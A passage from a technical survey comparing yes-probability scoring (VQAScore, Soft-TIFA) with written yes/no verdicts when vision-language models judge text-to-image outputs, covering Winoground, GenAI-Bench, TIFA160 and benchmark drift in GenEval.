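| Image B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

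Image A has the higher plain score, but image B has the higher normalised score. Ramos and colleagues deliberately use plain scores so that probability on other tokens lowers the image's score and the model isn't forced to choose between yes and no. That makes sense if the 0.40 for image B went to words like "Partly". It makes much less sense if it went to "The", as in "The figure shows a cow", because the model's style of answering then lowers image B's score. The normalised score ignores the other tokens in both cases, so it can be high even when "Yes" and "No" are both unlikely. With 0.02 on "Yes" and 0.01 on "No", it is 0.67, based on 3% of the distribution. The sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities is therefore worth recording with either score.

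### Other words and other questions

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much probability can end up elsewhere. They scored Winoground with P(Yes), and then with P(No) multiplied by −1 so that higher is better. If the two answers took up all the probability, the two scores would order everything identically. With CLIP-FlanT5 they nearly did, with group scores of 46.0% and 46.3%. Lin and colleagues then asked the model to answer "correct or wrong" or "true or false":

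| Words in the question | Score from the positive word | Score from the negative word |
|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| correct / wrong | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| true / false | 29.8 | 42.5 |

For the last two pairs, much of the probability must have gone to other tokens, in amounts that varied between images. Some may have gone to lower-case "correct" and "true", since the code scores only one spelling. Adding up the spellings in a normalised score might have reduced the gap, but the experiment did not test this. Longer answers didn't help either. The probability of "Yes it does" gave a group score of only 17.0%, although Lin and colleagues also removed the request to answer yes or no for that test.

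The rest of the question also affects the score, and how much depends on the backbone. Across 16 templates, CLIP-FlanT5's group score stayed between 40.8% and 46.5%, while LLaVA-1.5's ranged from 18.2% to 35.0%. LLaVA-1.5 did best when the question asked for a single word or phrase. Scores from different templates are therefore not comparable, even with the same model and images.

Other word pairs can measure qualities besides alignment. To score how good an image looks, one can ask the model about its quality and calculate P(good) / (P(good) + P(poor)). The arithmetic is the same as for the normalised yes/no score, but a good-looking image can score well even if it doesn't match its prompt.

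### Asking the question both ways

Han, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *EvalMuse-40K*, designed a method that counters yes-bias by asking about each element of the prompt twice. The model first reads the prompt. It then has to say whether the answer to a question such as "Is the dog wet?" is "yes" in this image, and in a separate run whether the answer is "no". P_T is the normalised score for the version that proposes the right answer, and P_F is the score for the version that proposes the wrong one. The two are combined as

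S = (P_T + 1 − P_F) / 2

Suppose the picture shows a dry dog, and a model with a strong yes-bias gives P_T = 0.60 and P_F = 0.90. Using the first question alone would wrongly classify the dog as wet. The combined score is (0.60 + (1 − 0.90))/2 = 0.35, which is below one half and so correctly classifies the dog as not wet.

If an unbiased model would give p to the first version and 1 − p to the second, and the bias adds b to each, then the bias cancels and S = (p + b + 1 − (1 − p) − b)/2 = p. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, it is more realistic to assume that the bias adds a constant to the log-odds. S is then closer to 0.5 than p is, but on the same side.

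Han and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Qwen2-VL. They averaged the element scores for each image and compared the averages with people's overall ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.541 with only the positive version, 0.556 with only the negative version and 0.575 with both. Using both takes twice the computation for a modest gain, some of which may come simply from averaging two noisy measurements. Removing the prompt from the question lowered the correlation to 0.558, so including it seems to have helped the model more than it misled it here.

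Under this method, a score near 0.5 can mean that the model is unsure about both versions, with P_T and P_F around 0.5, or that it confidently agrees with both, with P_T and P_F around 0.95. In the second case the model is contradicting itself, which is a reason to distrust its answer to that question altogether. Telling the two cases apart requires keeping both P_T and P_F.

### The written answer as a threshold

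If each answer has one spelling and no other token is more probable, greedy decoding is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5 to the normalised score, or zero to the log-odds. Pictures scoring 0.51 and 0.99 therefore both get "Yes". If an answer has several spellings, the written answer can differ from the one the threshold gives. For example, a model that gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.25 to "yes" and 0.40 to "No" writes "No", although its total for "Yes" is 0.55. With sampling, pictures on either side of the threshold can get either answer, but each run still yields only one word.

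Gulati and Wunder describe the written verdict as a one-bit version of the probability, and the loss shows up in AUROC. With only two possible scores, every comparison between two accepted items or two rejected items is a tie and counts half, so the formula reduces to

AUROC = (share of good items accepted + share of bad items rejected) / 2

If a judge's written verdicts accept every matching image and 80% of the others, those verdicts have an AUROC of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, even if the judge's yes-probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. In Gulati and Wunder's tests of three open models on two sets of maths problems, the written verdicts had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.70, and the normalised yes-probabilities between 0.70 and 0.87. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5 on grade-school problems, where the verdicts scored 0.58 and the probabilities 0.87. These tests used only text, so they support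 the general argument but don't show how large the gain is for images.

Very low probabilities can also carry information. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. Asked to list the emotions in one portrait, Gemma 4 12B named ten but left out elation, which three of the four experts had seen. Asked directly whether the face expressed elation, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.011. This was far below any sensible threshold, but higher than the probability it gave for elation on 84% of the portraits.

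Hallmen and colleagues compared both methods for eleven open models on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The models' average agreement with an individual expert was 0.425 when they wrote lists of ratings and 0.553 with yes-probabilities, compared with 0.468 between two experts. About half of the improvement came from reading the probability, and the other half from asking about one emotion at a time. Hallmen and colleagues converted the probabilities to the experts' scale of 0 to 7 using only each probability's rank among the portraits, so the scores don't depend on whether the probabilities are calibrated, for example whether a value of 0.011 means a 1.1% chance of elation.

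### A Winoground example

The effect of the threshold is easiest to see on a Winoground example. Suppose a judge's yes-probabilities are these:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Image 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. The probability of "Yes" is at least 0.64 for all four pairings, so the judge writes "Yes" four times. Every comparison is then a tie, and the example earns no points. When the probabilities are used as scores instead, each image scores higher with its own caption (0.92 against 0.71, and 0.88 against 0.64), and each caption scores higher with its own image (0.92 against 0.64, and 0.88 against 0.71). The example then passes the text, image and group tests.

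This judge may have a yes-bias. Suppose a model without that bias gives 0.72 and 0.35 to the first image and 0.28 and 0.62 to the second. It would write "Yes", "No", "No" and "Yes", all correct. A constant yes-bias that added 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" in all four cases would produce the probabilities in the table and turn the two correct "No" answers into "Yes". The order of the probabilities would stay the same, because adding the same amount to two log-odds doesn't change which is larger. Comparing scores therefore cancels a constant yes-bias without anyone having to measure it.

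Moving the threshold could also correct the written answers. Any threshold between 0.71 and 0.88 gives the right answer in all four cases. But choosing that threshold requires the probabilities and some labelled examples.

Some biases vary with the caption or the image. Suppose the wording of caption 2 adds another 2 to the judge's log-odds with either image. The probabilities for caption 2 rise to about 0.95 and 0.98. Image 1 now scores 0.95 with the wrong caption and 0.92 with the right one, so the example fails the text test. It still passes the image test, because the log-odds for both images rose by the same amount. Similarly, comparing several generators' outputs for the same prompt removes any bias that comes from the prompt, because the outputs share it. A bias that comes from the image, such as a preference for sharp photographs, remains.

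A constant bias in the log-odds preserves the order of scores on each prompt, but it can change which generator has the higher average. Suppose that, without bias, generator A scores 0.50 on both of two prompts and generator B scores 0.90 and 0.20, so B leads on average, 0.55 to 0.50. If the bias adds 2 to all the log-odds, A's scores become 0.88 and 0.88 and B's become 0.99 and 0.65, so A now leads, 0.88 to 0.82. The ranking changes because the bias squeezes the high scores together. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this, but a few extreme scores can then dominate the average.

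### When the probability does not help

All of this assumes that the probability falls when the picture is wrong. If the model does not detect the error, any small difference between the scores is noise, and they are no more informative than a tie, although they look more precise. The probability could even be higher for the wrong picture if that picture is clearer or more typical.

Scores can also cluster near the ends of the scale. In Gulati and Wunder's six tests, between 68% and 96% of the yes-probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Exact ties were much less of a problem than this suggests. Gemma 3's scores for 1,319 grade-school answers took 144 different values, and the largest group of identical scores had 64 members. A written verdict would have sorted all the answers into two groups. Scores this close together can still rank outputs by differences in the third or fourth decimal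 place, but rounding them to two decimals before saving loses most of that ranking. Fixed thresholds are also of little use, since moving one from 0.8 to 0.6 would affect very few outputs.

A middling score is also hard to interpret, because uncertainty about the picture and uncertainty about the question both lower it. The pale disc may be hard to identify as the moon, or the picture may be clear but "over" could mean either higher up in the picture or directly above. Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that the type of prompt matters a great deal. People gave Stable Diffusion 2.1's images an average of 2.4 out of 5 on prompts that involve counting and 2.9 on prompts that involve negation, such as a dog without a collar. VQAScore reversed that order, giving 0.68 for counting and 0.54 for negation. Its scores would suggest that the generator is worse at negation, when the judge may simply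 assign a lower probability to "Yes" for sentences that contain a negation.

Ramos and colleagues separate out some of the doubt about the question. Their method splits the prompt into several yes/no questions, and the model answers each one twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The weight of a question is the gap between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the answer from the prompt:

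weight = |P(Yes | prompt, question) − P(No | prompt, question)|

For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach", a model answering "Is the dog wet?" from the prompt might give "Yes" a probability of 0.98 and "No" 0.01. The question's weight is the difference, 0.97. For "Is the dog large?", both probabilities might be 0.45, so the weight is zero and the question doesn't affect the score, however the dog looks. The answer from the prompt also shows which answer to expect from the image, so a "No" can raise the score. If the prompt asks for a dog without a collar, the right answer to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" is "No", and scoring by the probability of "Yes" alone would penalise a correct image.

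The method lowers the weight only of questions that the prompt leaves open. If the prompt asks for a large dog, the model can answer "Is the dog large?" from the prompt alone with near certainty, so the question keeps its full weight, even though the model may still be unsure how big a large dog has to be. The method also doesn't help with a single question about whether the output matches the whole prompt, because the answer from the prompt alone is always yes.

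## How much does the probability add when judging images?

Lin and colleagues first argued for VQAScore in April 2024. They ran it and three decomposed methods on the same backbones, so the difference in scores could not come from a better model. The table gives the Winoground group scores in percent. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 were both widely used open models at the time.

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP-FlanT5 |
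|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 14.5 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Davidsonian questions | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| VQ2 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| VQAScore | 28.5 | 29.8 | 46.0 |

All three decomposed methods scored below chance (16.7%) on every backbone. An evaluator that had GPT-4V write a rating scored 36.3%, and people scored 85.5%. Lin and colleagues could not compute VQAScore with GPT-4V because its API did not return answer probabilities.

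### CLIP-FlanT5

Lin and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 because they suspected that the usual design of vision-language models limited their performance. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the image the same way whatever the question is. CLIP-FlanT5 is built on FlanT5, a Google language model with an encoder that lets every token draw on every other and a decoder that then produces the answer. When the question is whether the moon is over the cow, the word "over" can influence how the model processes the image tokens.

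The training followed LLaVA-1.5's recipe. The first stage trained the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model on 558,000 captioned images. The second stage trained both that network and the language model on a mixture of 665,000 public visual question answering samples. Without the second stage, the 11-billion-parameter version had a group score of 11.0%, and a version with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 in place of FlanT5 had 0.8%. A yes-probability is evidently of little use until the model has learned to answer questions about images.

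After both stages, even a 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 (34.8%) beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 (29.8%). Lin and colleagues partly credit the two-way encoder, but FlanT5 had also been trained on more than 400 language datasets, including difficult question answering. These advantages are not enough on their own, since InstructBLIP also contains an 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 and reached only 28.5%.

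### Agreement with human ratings in 2024

VQAScore's lead was smaller when Lin and colleagues compared it with human judgements of generated images. On three sets of images that people had marked as matching their prompts or not, VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.79, while Davidsonian questions with the same model had 0.79, 0.69 and 0.76. The gap between backbones was also smaller. On the first 527 prompts of GenAI-Bench, VQAScore's pairwise accuracy was 63.3% with CLIP-FlanT5 and 62.1% with LLaVA-1.5, although their Winoground scores were 16 points apart. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, had an accuracy of 58.7%, and CLIPScore had 52.2%.

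On TIFA160, which method does better depends on the measure. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore has higher pairwise accuracy than Davidsonian questions, 66.4% to 54.3%, but a lower Kendall correlation, 0.42 to 0.45. This is probably because scores made of hard yes/no answers often tie. Saxon and colleagues point out that rank correlations are higher when a metric ties where the reference ties. Suppose four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. Scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect Spearman correlation. Scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 also rank images with fewer errors higher, but breaking the tie lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.95 and the tie-adjusted Kendall correlation to 0.91. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem by treating small differences as ties.

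Winoground counts every tie as an error, so it tends to exaggerate the advantage of reading probabilities, whereas rank correlations tend to understate it.

### Two changes at once

VQAScore uses a different question from TIFA and the Davidsonian method and also scores the answer differently, so the 2024 comparison of the methods can't show which change helped.

VQ2's result does not settle whether the question matters more than the probability. VQ2 asks several questions and averages probabilities, and with LLaVA-1.5 its group score was only 10.0%, lower than TIFA's. But by Lin and colleagues' description, their version of VQ2 asked open questions and read the probability of the expected answer, instead of using the yes/no questions of Yarom and colleagues. One of its questions for "the moon is over the cow" was "What part of the sun is above the cow?", with "the moon" as the expected answer.

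The probability of an open answer depends on its length and wording as well as on the image. A model that correctly identifies the moon might still assign a higher probability to "moon" or "a full moon" than to the expected answer. This should matter most when comparing two captions, because they lead to different questions and answers, and least when comparing two images for one caption. The results fit this explanation. With LLaVA-1.5, VQ2 scored 14.0% for text, which compares captions, and 27.3% for images. The other two backbones show the same pattern. Yarom and colleagues' yes/no version, run on Google's larger PaLI-17B, did not have this weakness and scored 47.0% for text and 42.2% for images.

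That version had a group score of 30.5%, compared with 11.3% for TIFA on the same model. This favours the probability, although the two methods also use different questions. The low score of the 2024 rerun is therefore a reason for caution about the probabilities of open answers and has little bearing on yes-probabilities.

Lin and colleagues did separate the two changes in a smaller experiment. Using CLIP-FlanT5 throughout, they combined each form of question with each way of reading the answer. These are the Winoground group scores in percent:

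| | Written answer | Yes-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian questions | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| One question with the whole prompt | 15.3 | 46.0 |

Reading the probability instead of the written answer adds 18.5 points with Davidsonian questions and 30.7 with a single question. Switching from Davidsonian questions to a single question adds 5.5 points with written answers and 17.7 with probabilities. Each change adds more when the other is also made, so the total gain of 36.2 points can't be divided uniquely between them. It makes sense that the probability matters more for a single question, because one written answer can only be "Yes" or "No", while the average of several can take intermediate values.

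Luck inflates both gains. Allowing for one failed example in six, as before, luck could account for about 15 of the 18.5 points gained with Davidsonian questions and 14 of the 30.7 gained with a single question. The allowance is rough, but with it, this experiment provides little firm evidence that probabilities improve decomposed scoring.

### The same questions with hard and soft answers

In October 2026, Ramos and colleagues ran a stronger test, comparing hard and soft answers to identical questions. They used Qwen3.5-27B to write yes/no questions for each prompt (about five on average for GenAI-Bench) and then answer them from the image. The hard score is the share of "Yes" answers, and the soft score is the average probability of "Yes".

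To see what the soft score can add, suppose the prompt is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", and the model gives these probabilities for two images:

| Question | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Is the dog wet? | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Is the dog standing? | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Is the dog on a beach? | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Is the dog next to the ocean? | 0.45 | 0.30 |
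| Hard score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Soft score | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Both images fail one question out of five, so their hard scores tie. The soft score puts image A ahead, because the model gives "yes" a lower probability when asked whether the dog in image B is wet and whether it is standing. Ties like this are common among good images. When Ramos and colleagues ran the Davidsonian method with hard answers, between 31% and 41% of images got a perfect score, so the method could not rank those images against each other.

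The results of the controlled test were mixed:

| Measure | Hard answers | Soft answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground group score | 48.5% | 64.8% |
| Spearman correlation on GenAI-Bench | 0.513 | 0.546 |
| Accuracy on NegBench | 21.9% | 19.1% |

Luck could again explain about 9 of the 16.3 points gained on Winoground. The gain of 0.033 on GenAI-Bench is small but more convincing, because breaking ties at random would, if anything, lower a correlation. Ramos and colleagues don't give a margin of error for this gain. For a difference of 0.022 between two other methods on the same images, their 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.028, so the gain of 0.033 is probably more than noise.

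NegBench tests negation using 5,914 photographs, each with four captions, one of them correct. Many captions mention something that is absent, such as "a kitchen with no people". Hard and soft answers both scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Both scores wrongly treat "Yes" as the right answer to every question, although the right answer was "No" for 87% of the questions about captions built around a negation.

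Reading the probability cannot fix a rule that rewards the wrong answer, and it may make the judge apply that rule more consistently. Ramos and colleagues' own method avoids this problem because it takes the expected answer from the prompt.

Negation also seems to lower the measured benefit of soft answers on GenAI-Bench. Ramos and colleagues compared the Davidsonian method, with hard answers, against soft answers to their own questions on eleven backbones. Soft answers had the higher correlation with all eleven on TIFA160, but on GenAI-Bench they were ahead with only six, behind with four and level with one. With Qwen3.5-27B, on GenAI-Bench prompts that involve negation, the correlation was 0.06 for soft answers and 0.26 for hard ones. On prompts that require none of the advanced skills, such as negation, counting or comparison, soft answers led by 0.66 to 0.59. The two methods use different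 questions, so not all of that lead comes from the probability. Still, the average gain of 0.033 in the controlled test may understate what soft answers add when the expected answers are right.

In their portrait experiment, Hallmen and colleagues added a condition in which the model rated one emotion at a time by writing a single digit from 0 to 7. This separated the effect of the question from the effect of how the answer was read. Yes-probabilities still agreed better with the experts than the written digits did. Rating an emotion in a face differs from checking an image against its prompt, but this is further evidence that the probability helps when the question is already specific.

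### Five backbones on TIFA160

*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compared written answers with VQAScore on five open models. For the written answers, each model wrote multiple-choice questions from the prompt, filtered them and answered them from the image. The score was the share it got right. For VQAScore, the same model answered one yes/no question about the whole prompt. The table shows correlations with human ratings on TIFA160.

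| Backbone | Spearman, written answers | Spearman, VQAScore | Kendall, written answers | Kendall, VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.579 | 0.606 | 0.463 | 0.437 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.587 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.384 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.607 | 0.735 | 0.476 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.603 | 0.695 | 0.477 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.658 | 0.746 | 0.523 | 0.563 |

With four of the five models, VQAScore has a higher Spearman correlation than written answers, by 0.03 to 0.13. With Molmo, written answers are better on both measures. With Llama-3.2, which method is better depends on the measure, perhaps because scores based on the share of correct answers tie more often than probabilities do.

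Chen and colleagues suggest that Molmo writes questions that better distinguish images. But its written-answer correlation is about the same as those of the other models, apart from Qwen3-VL-32B, while its VQAScore correlation is the lowest of the five. It is equally plausible that Molmo gives poor probabilities for a single question about the whole prompt. Overall, the choice of backbone affected VQAScore more than written answers, with Spearman correlations ranging from 0.543 to 0.746 for VQAScore and from 0.579 to 0.658 for written answers. Because a good result with one model may not carry over to another, it is worth checking a new backbone against some human ratings before relying on its probabilities.

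Like the 2024 comparison of methods, this one changes both the question and the way the answer is read. Its images also come from generators such as minDALL-E and early versions of Stable Diffusion, which made larger mistakes than current ones. The results may not generalize to subtle errors, for which a graded score should be most useful.

### Changing the backbone

Ramos and colleagues moved VQAScore to a newer model, keeping the original question and changing nothing else. The table gives Winoground group scores and Spearman correlations with human ratings. The Winoground score for CLIP-FlanT5 comes from Lin and colleagues.

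| Backbone | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.616 | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.657 | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.527 | 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.369 | 19.8% |
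| Gemma-4-31B | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.555 | 72.8% |

Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model, raised VQAScore's correlation by 0.075 on GenAI-Bench and 0.124 on RichHF-18K. On those two benchmarks, VQAScore then overtook every evaluator in Ramos and colleagues' comparison that had been trained on human ratings or preferences. But the swap lowered the correlation by 0.037 on TIFA160.

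The 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 had almost the same correlation on GenAI-Bench, although the larger one scored 9 points higher on Winoground. Newer models weren't always better. Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Qwen3.6-27B on all four tests, and Gemma-4-12B, which has no vision encoder, scored below CLIP-FlanT5 on all of them.

On GenAI-Bench, changing the backbone or the question made more difference than using probabilities did in the controlled test. Switching from CLIP-FlanT5 to Qwen3.5-27B, with a single question in both cases, added 0.145. Asking Qwen3.5-27B one question instead of several smaller ones, with probabilities used in both cases, added 0.152, from 0.546 to 0.698. Using probabilities for the smaller questions added 0.033.

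The probability still matters despite these figures. A single question gets a graded score only from its probability, so part of the 0.152 depends on the probability too. Another part comes from the failure on negation, which a question containing the whole prompt largely avoids. On GenAI-Bench prompts that require no advanced skills, the single question led by only 0.02, and on TIFA160 the several soft questions did slightly better, at 0.762 against 0.737.

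Good questions may also make up for a smaller model. In *SVGFaith*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied images in SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes instead of pixels. A 9-billion-parameter model trained for the task splits the prompt into small yes/no requirements. An ordinary Qwen3.5-9B then scores each one by its normalised yes-probability, and a low score on one requirement reduces the scores of those that depend on it. Three people compared 1,327 pairs of outputs from six generators. The method agreed with the final human labels on 88.0% of the pairs, while individual annotators agreed with those labels 87.5% of the time on average.

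The method also beat a judge based on Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model in the same family. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the probability, because the larger judge did not work from the same list of requirements. Liang and colleagues also give no credit for ties, which penalises any judge that uses only a few different scores. After running all the methods, they reviewed pairs on which several methods disagreed with the human majority, corrected 12 labels and removed 25 pairs. These changes affected fewer than 3% of the pairs but could have raised the measured agreement slightly.

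## Should the judge be asked one question or many?

A single question about the whole prompt lets the judge consider the scene as a whole but produces only one number. For example, if the prompt is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" and the generator draws five bicycles but gets everything else right, the probability of "Yes" may fall only a little, and the number doesn't show whether a count, a colour or the position lowered it. Separate questions about the number of bicycles, their colour and so on can locate the error, which someone needs to know to improve the generator.

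Splitting a caption into separate questions loses context. "The moon is over the cow" and "the cow is over the moon" both lead to the questions of whether there is a moon and whether there is a cow, so only the question about position tells them apart. If the yes-probability for that question is 0.9 for the right caption and 0.3 for the wrong one, the averages over all three questions differ by 0.2.

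Sometimes the questions omit the relation. Ramos and colleagues tested two ways of writing questions for Winoground's caption pairs. When the model first broke each caption into separate facts, as in the Davidsonian method, 13% of the pairs had identical questions for both captions, so their scores had to tie. When the model wrote questions directly from the full caption, only 0.5% of pairs had identical questions, and the group score rose from 44.8% to 65.8%. Asking one question about the whole caption scored 75.5% with the same backbone.

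A single mistake can also affect several questions. If the cows are missing, the questions about their number, material and position no longer make sense. The Davidsonian method skips such questions. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which still uses hard yes/no answers, counts them all as failed, so a missing object lowers the score by several points and a wrong colour by only one.

### Soft-TIFA

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around small questions. A template assembles each of its 800 prompts from 3 to 10 elements, called atoms, which are drawn from lists of objects, attributes, counts and relations. Because the prompts come from a template, the questions can too. This ensures that every atom gets exactly one question, whereas a language model writing the questions might omit an atom or invent one.

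The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, reads the probability that the judge gives to the expected answer. The answer is "yes" for some questions and a number or a colour for others, so not all of these are yes-probabilities. For a picture of the bicycles and cows by the generator Flux.1-dev, Qwen3-VL-8B gave these:

| Question | Expected answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| How many bicycles are in the image? | four | 0.00000008 |
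| What color are the bicycles? | white | 0.99 |
| Are there any bicycles in the image? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.99 |
| How many cows are in the image? | three | 0.00000005 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are there any cows in the image? | yes | 0.99 |

With N questions and answer probabilities p₁ to p_N, the two versions of the score are

- arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N
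- geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean is 0.71, close to the share of atoms the judge accepts, five out of seven. The geometric mean is 0.01, because one very small factor makes the whole product small. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms are right and the geometric mean to estimate whether the whole prompt is. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026) uses the geometric mean because one violated requirement can invalidate the image.

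The geometric mean depends heavily on how small the low probabilities are. If the judge had given 0.01 to each of the two counts, it would still have rejected both, but the score would have been 0.27 instead of 0.01. The score also depends on the number of atoms in the prompt. One failed atom at 0.001, with all the others at 0.99, gives a score of 0.10 for a prompt with three atoms and 0.50 for one with ten.

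It nevertheless agreed best with people in most of the tests. Annotators checked each image against a list of its atoms, and the image counted as correct only if every atom was. The table gives the AUROC of each method against these labels.

| Backbone | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
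| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.924 | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o | 0.912 | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.906 |

TIFA differs from Soft-TIFA both in counting hard answers and in using questions written by a language model, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of probabilities alone. With Qwen3-VL-8B, moving from TIFA to Soft-TIFA with an arithmetic mean added 0.014. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, with the same questions and probabilities, added another 0.015. The choice of mean therefore mattered about as much as the other differences between TIFA and Soft-TIFA combined.

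With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better. Kamath and colleagues caution that it is unclear exactly what OpenAI's service returns as token probabilities. Across the Qwen models, newer backbones helped the single question more than the small questions, and the geometric mean's lead shrank from 0.060 to 0.021.

Small questions also show where the judge is weak. On images from four recent generators, people accepted 65% of the verb relations, such as one animal chasing another, while Soft-TIFA's average for them was 31%. When Soft-TIFA finds an error in a verb, the mistake may well be the judge's rather than the image generator's.

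### Benchmark drift

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 because the original GenEval, released in 2023, had stopped working. GenEval finds objects with a detector trained on the COCO photograph collection, identifies their colours with CLIP, and works out their positions from the boxes around them. It does not use a language model. When it was released, its judgments matched people's on 83% of images.

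Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight generators to see how well GenEval still worked. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval accepted and the percentage that people accepted for six of the generators, in rough order of release.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
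| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The gap grew to 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, far more than the gains of two or three points that papers on new generators often report. GenEval also ranked Gemini third, while people ranked it first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, in which the judge stays the same while the images become less like those it can handle. In one example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and birds in the sky.

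The problem persists when a multimodal model replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues calculated VQAScore's AUROC for each of the eight generators, using three Qwen backbones released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each backbone, VQAScore agreed well with people on images from generators older than the backbone and progressively less well on images from newer ones. Agreement fell less for the geometric mean of Soft-TIFA. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may be easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image, but they expect that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period.

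The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. People accepted only 10 of 400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 17 of 400 from Stable Diffusion XL, so the AUROCs for those two generators are based on very few correct images. Newer generators also make subtler mistakes, and a newer backbone may be better at noticing them. The experiment can't separate this explanation from unfamiliarity with the images.

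Drift does not rule out detectors permanently. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) built a scorer from current detection, colour and depth models. On 600 images, its kappa with the majority vote of three annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for one annotator against the other two. They had fitted some of the scorer's thresholds on 140 of those images, which may have raised its kappa slightly.

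Some recent papers add a second judge to avoid relying on one. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B on the same questions. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) adds Gemini's ratings of each atom to the Soft-TIFA score.

### How people rated the images

Which approach agrees better with people depends partly on how those people rated the images. GenEval 2's annotators checked atoms one by one, as Soft-TIFA does. TIFA160's guidelines told raters to count missing or wrong elements. GenAI-Bench's raters gave each image one overall rating. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison, the methods that ask several questions had correlations 0.09 to 0.22 higher on TIFA160 than on GenAI-Bench, while for VQAScore, which asks one question, the difference was 0.04.

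Elfatairy and colleagues gave people and judges the same questions about each object and statement in the prompt. An image passed only if every answer was right. Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.48 when it answered one question about the whole prompt, and 0.74 when it answered the separate questions. With the same change, kappa for VQAScore's original backbone rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

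Part of this gap comes from the threshold. Kappa needs a yes/no verdict, so Elfatairy and colleagues counted any probability above 0.5 as a yes, and that threshold may work poorly for a question about a whole prompt. When they used the probabilities as scores and compared them with the share of correct elements, separate questions were still better for six of eight judges, but by a smaller margin. With separate questions, the Kendall correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.63 for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 0.39 to 0.42 for VQAScore's backbone.

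A fairer test uses several kinds of human rating for the same images. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected four kinds: people gave an overall rating, marked the prompt word by word, answered Davidsonian questions, or chose between two images. The table compares VQAScore with Gecko, a method that asks many questions. Both use Google's Gemini Flash as the backbone. There are two sets of prompts, one from existing datasets and one that covers a list of skills. The first three rows are Spearman correlations.

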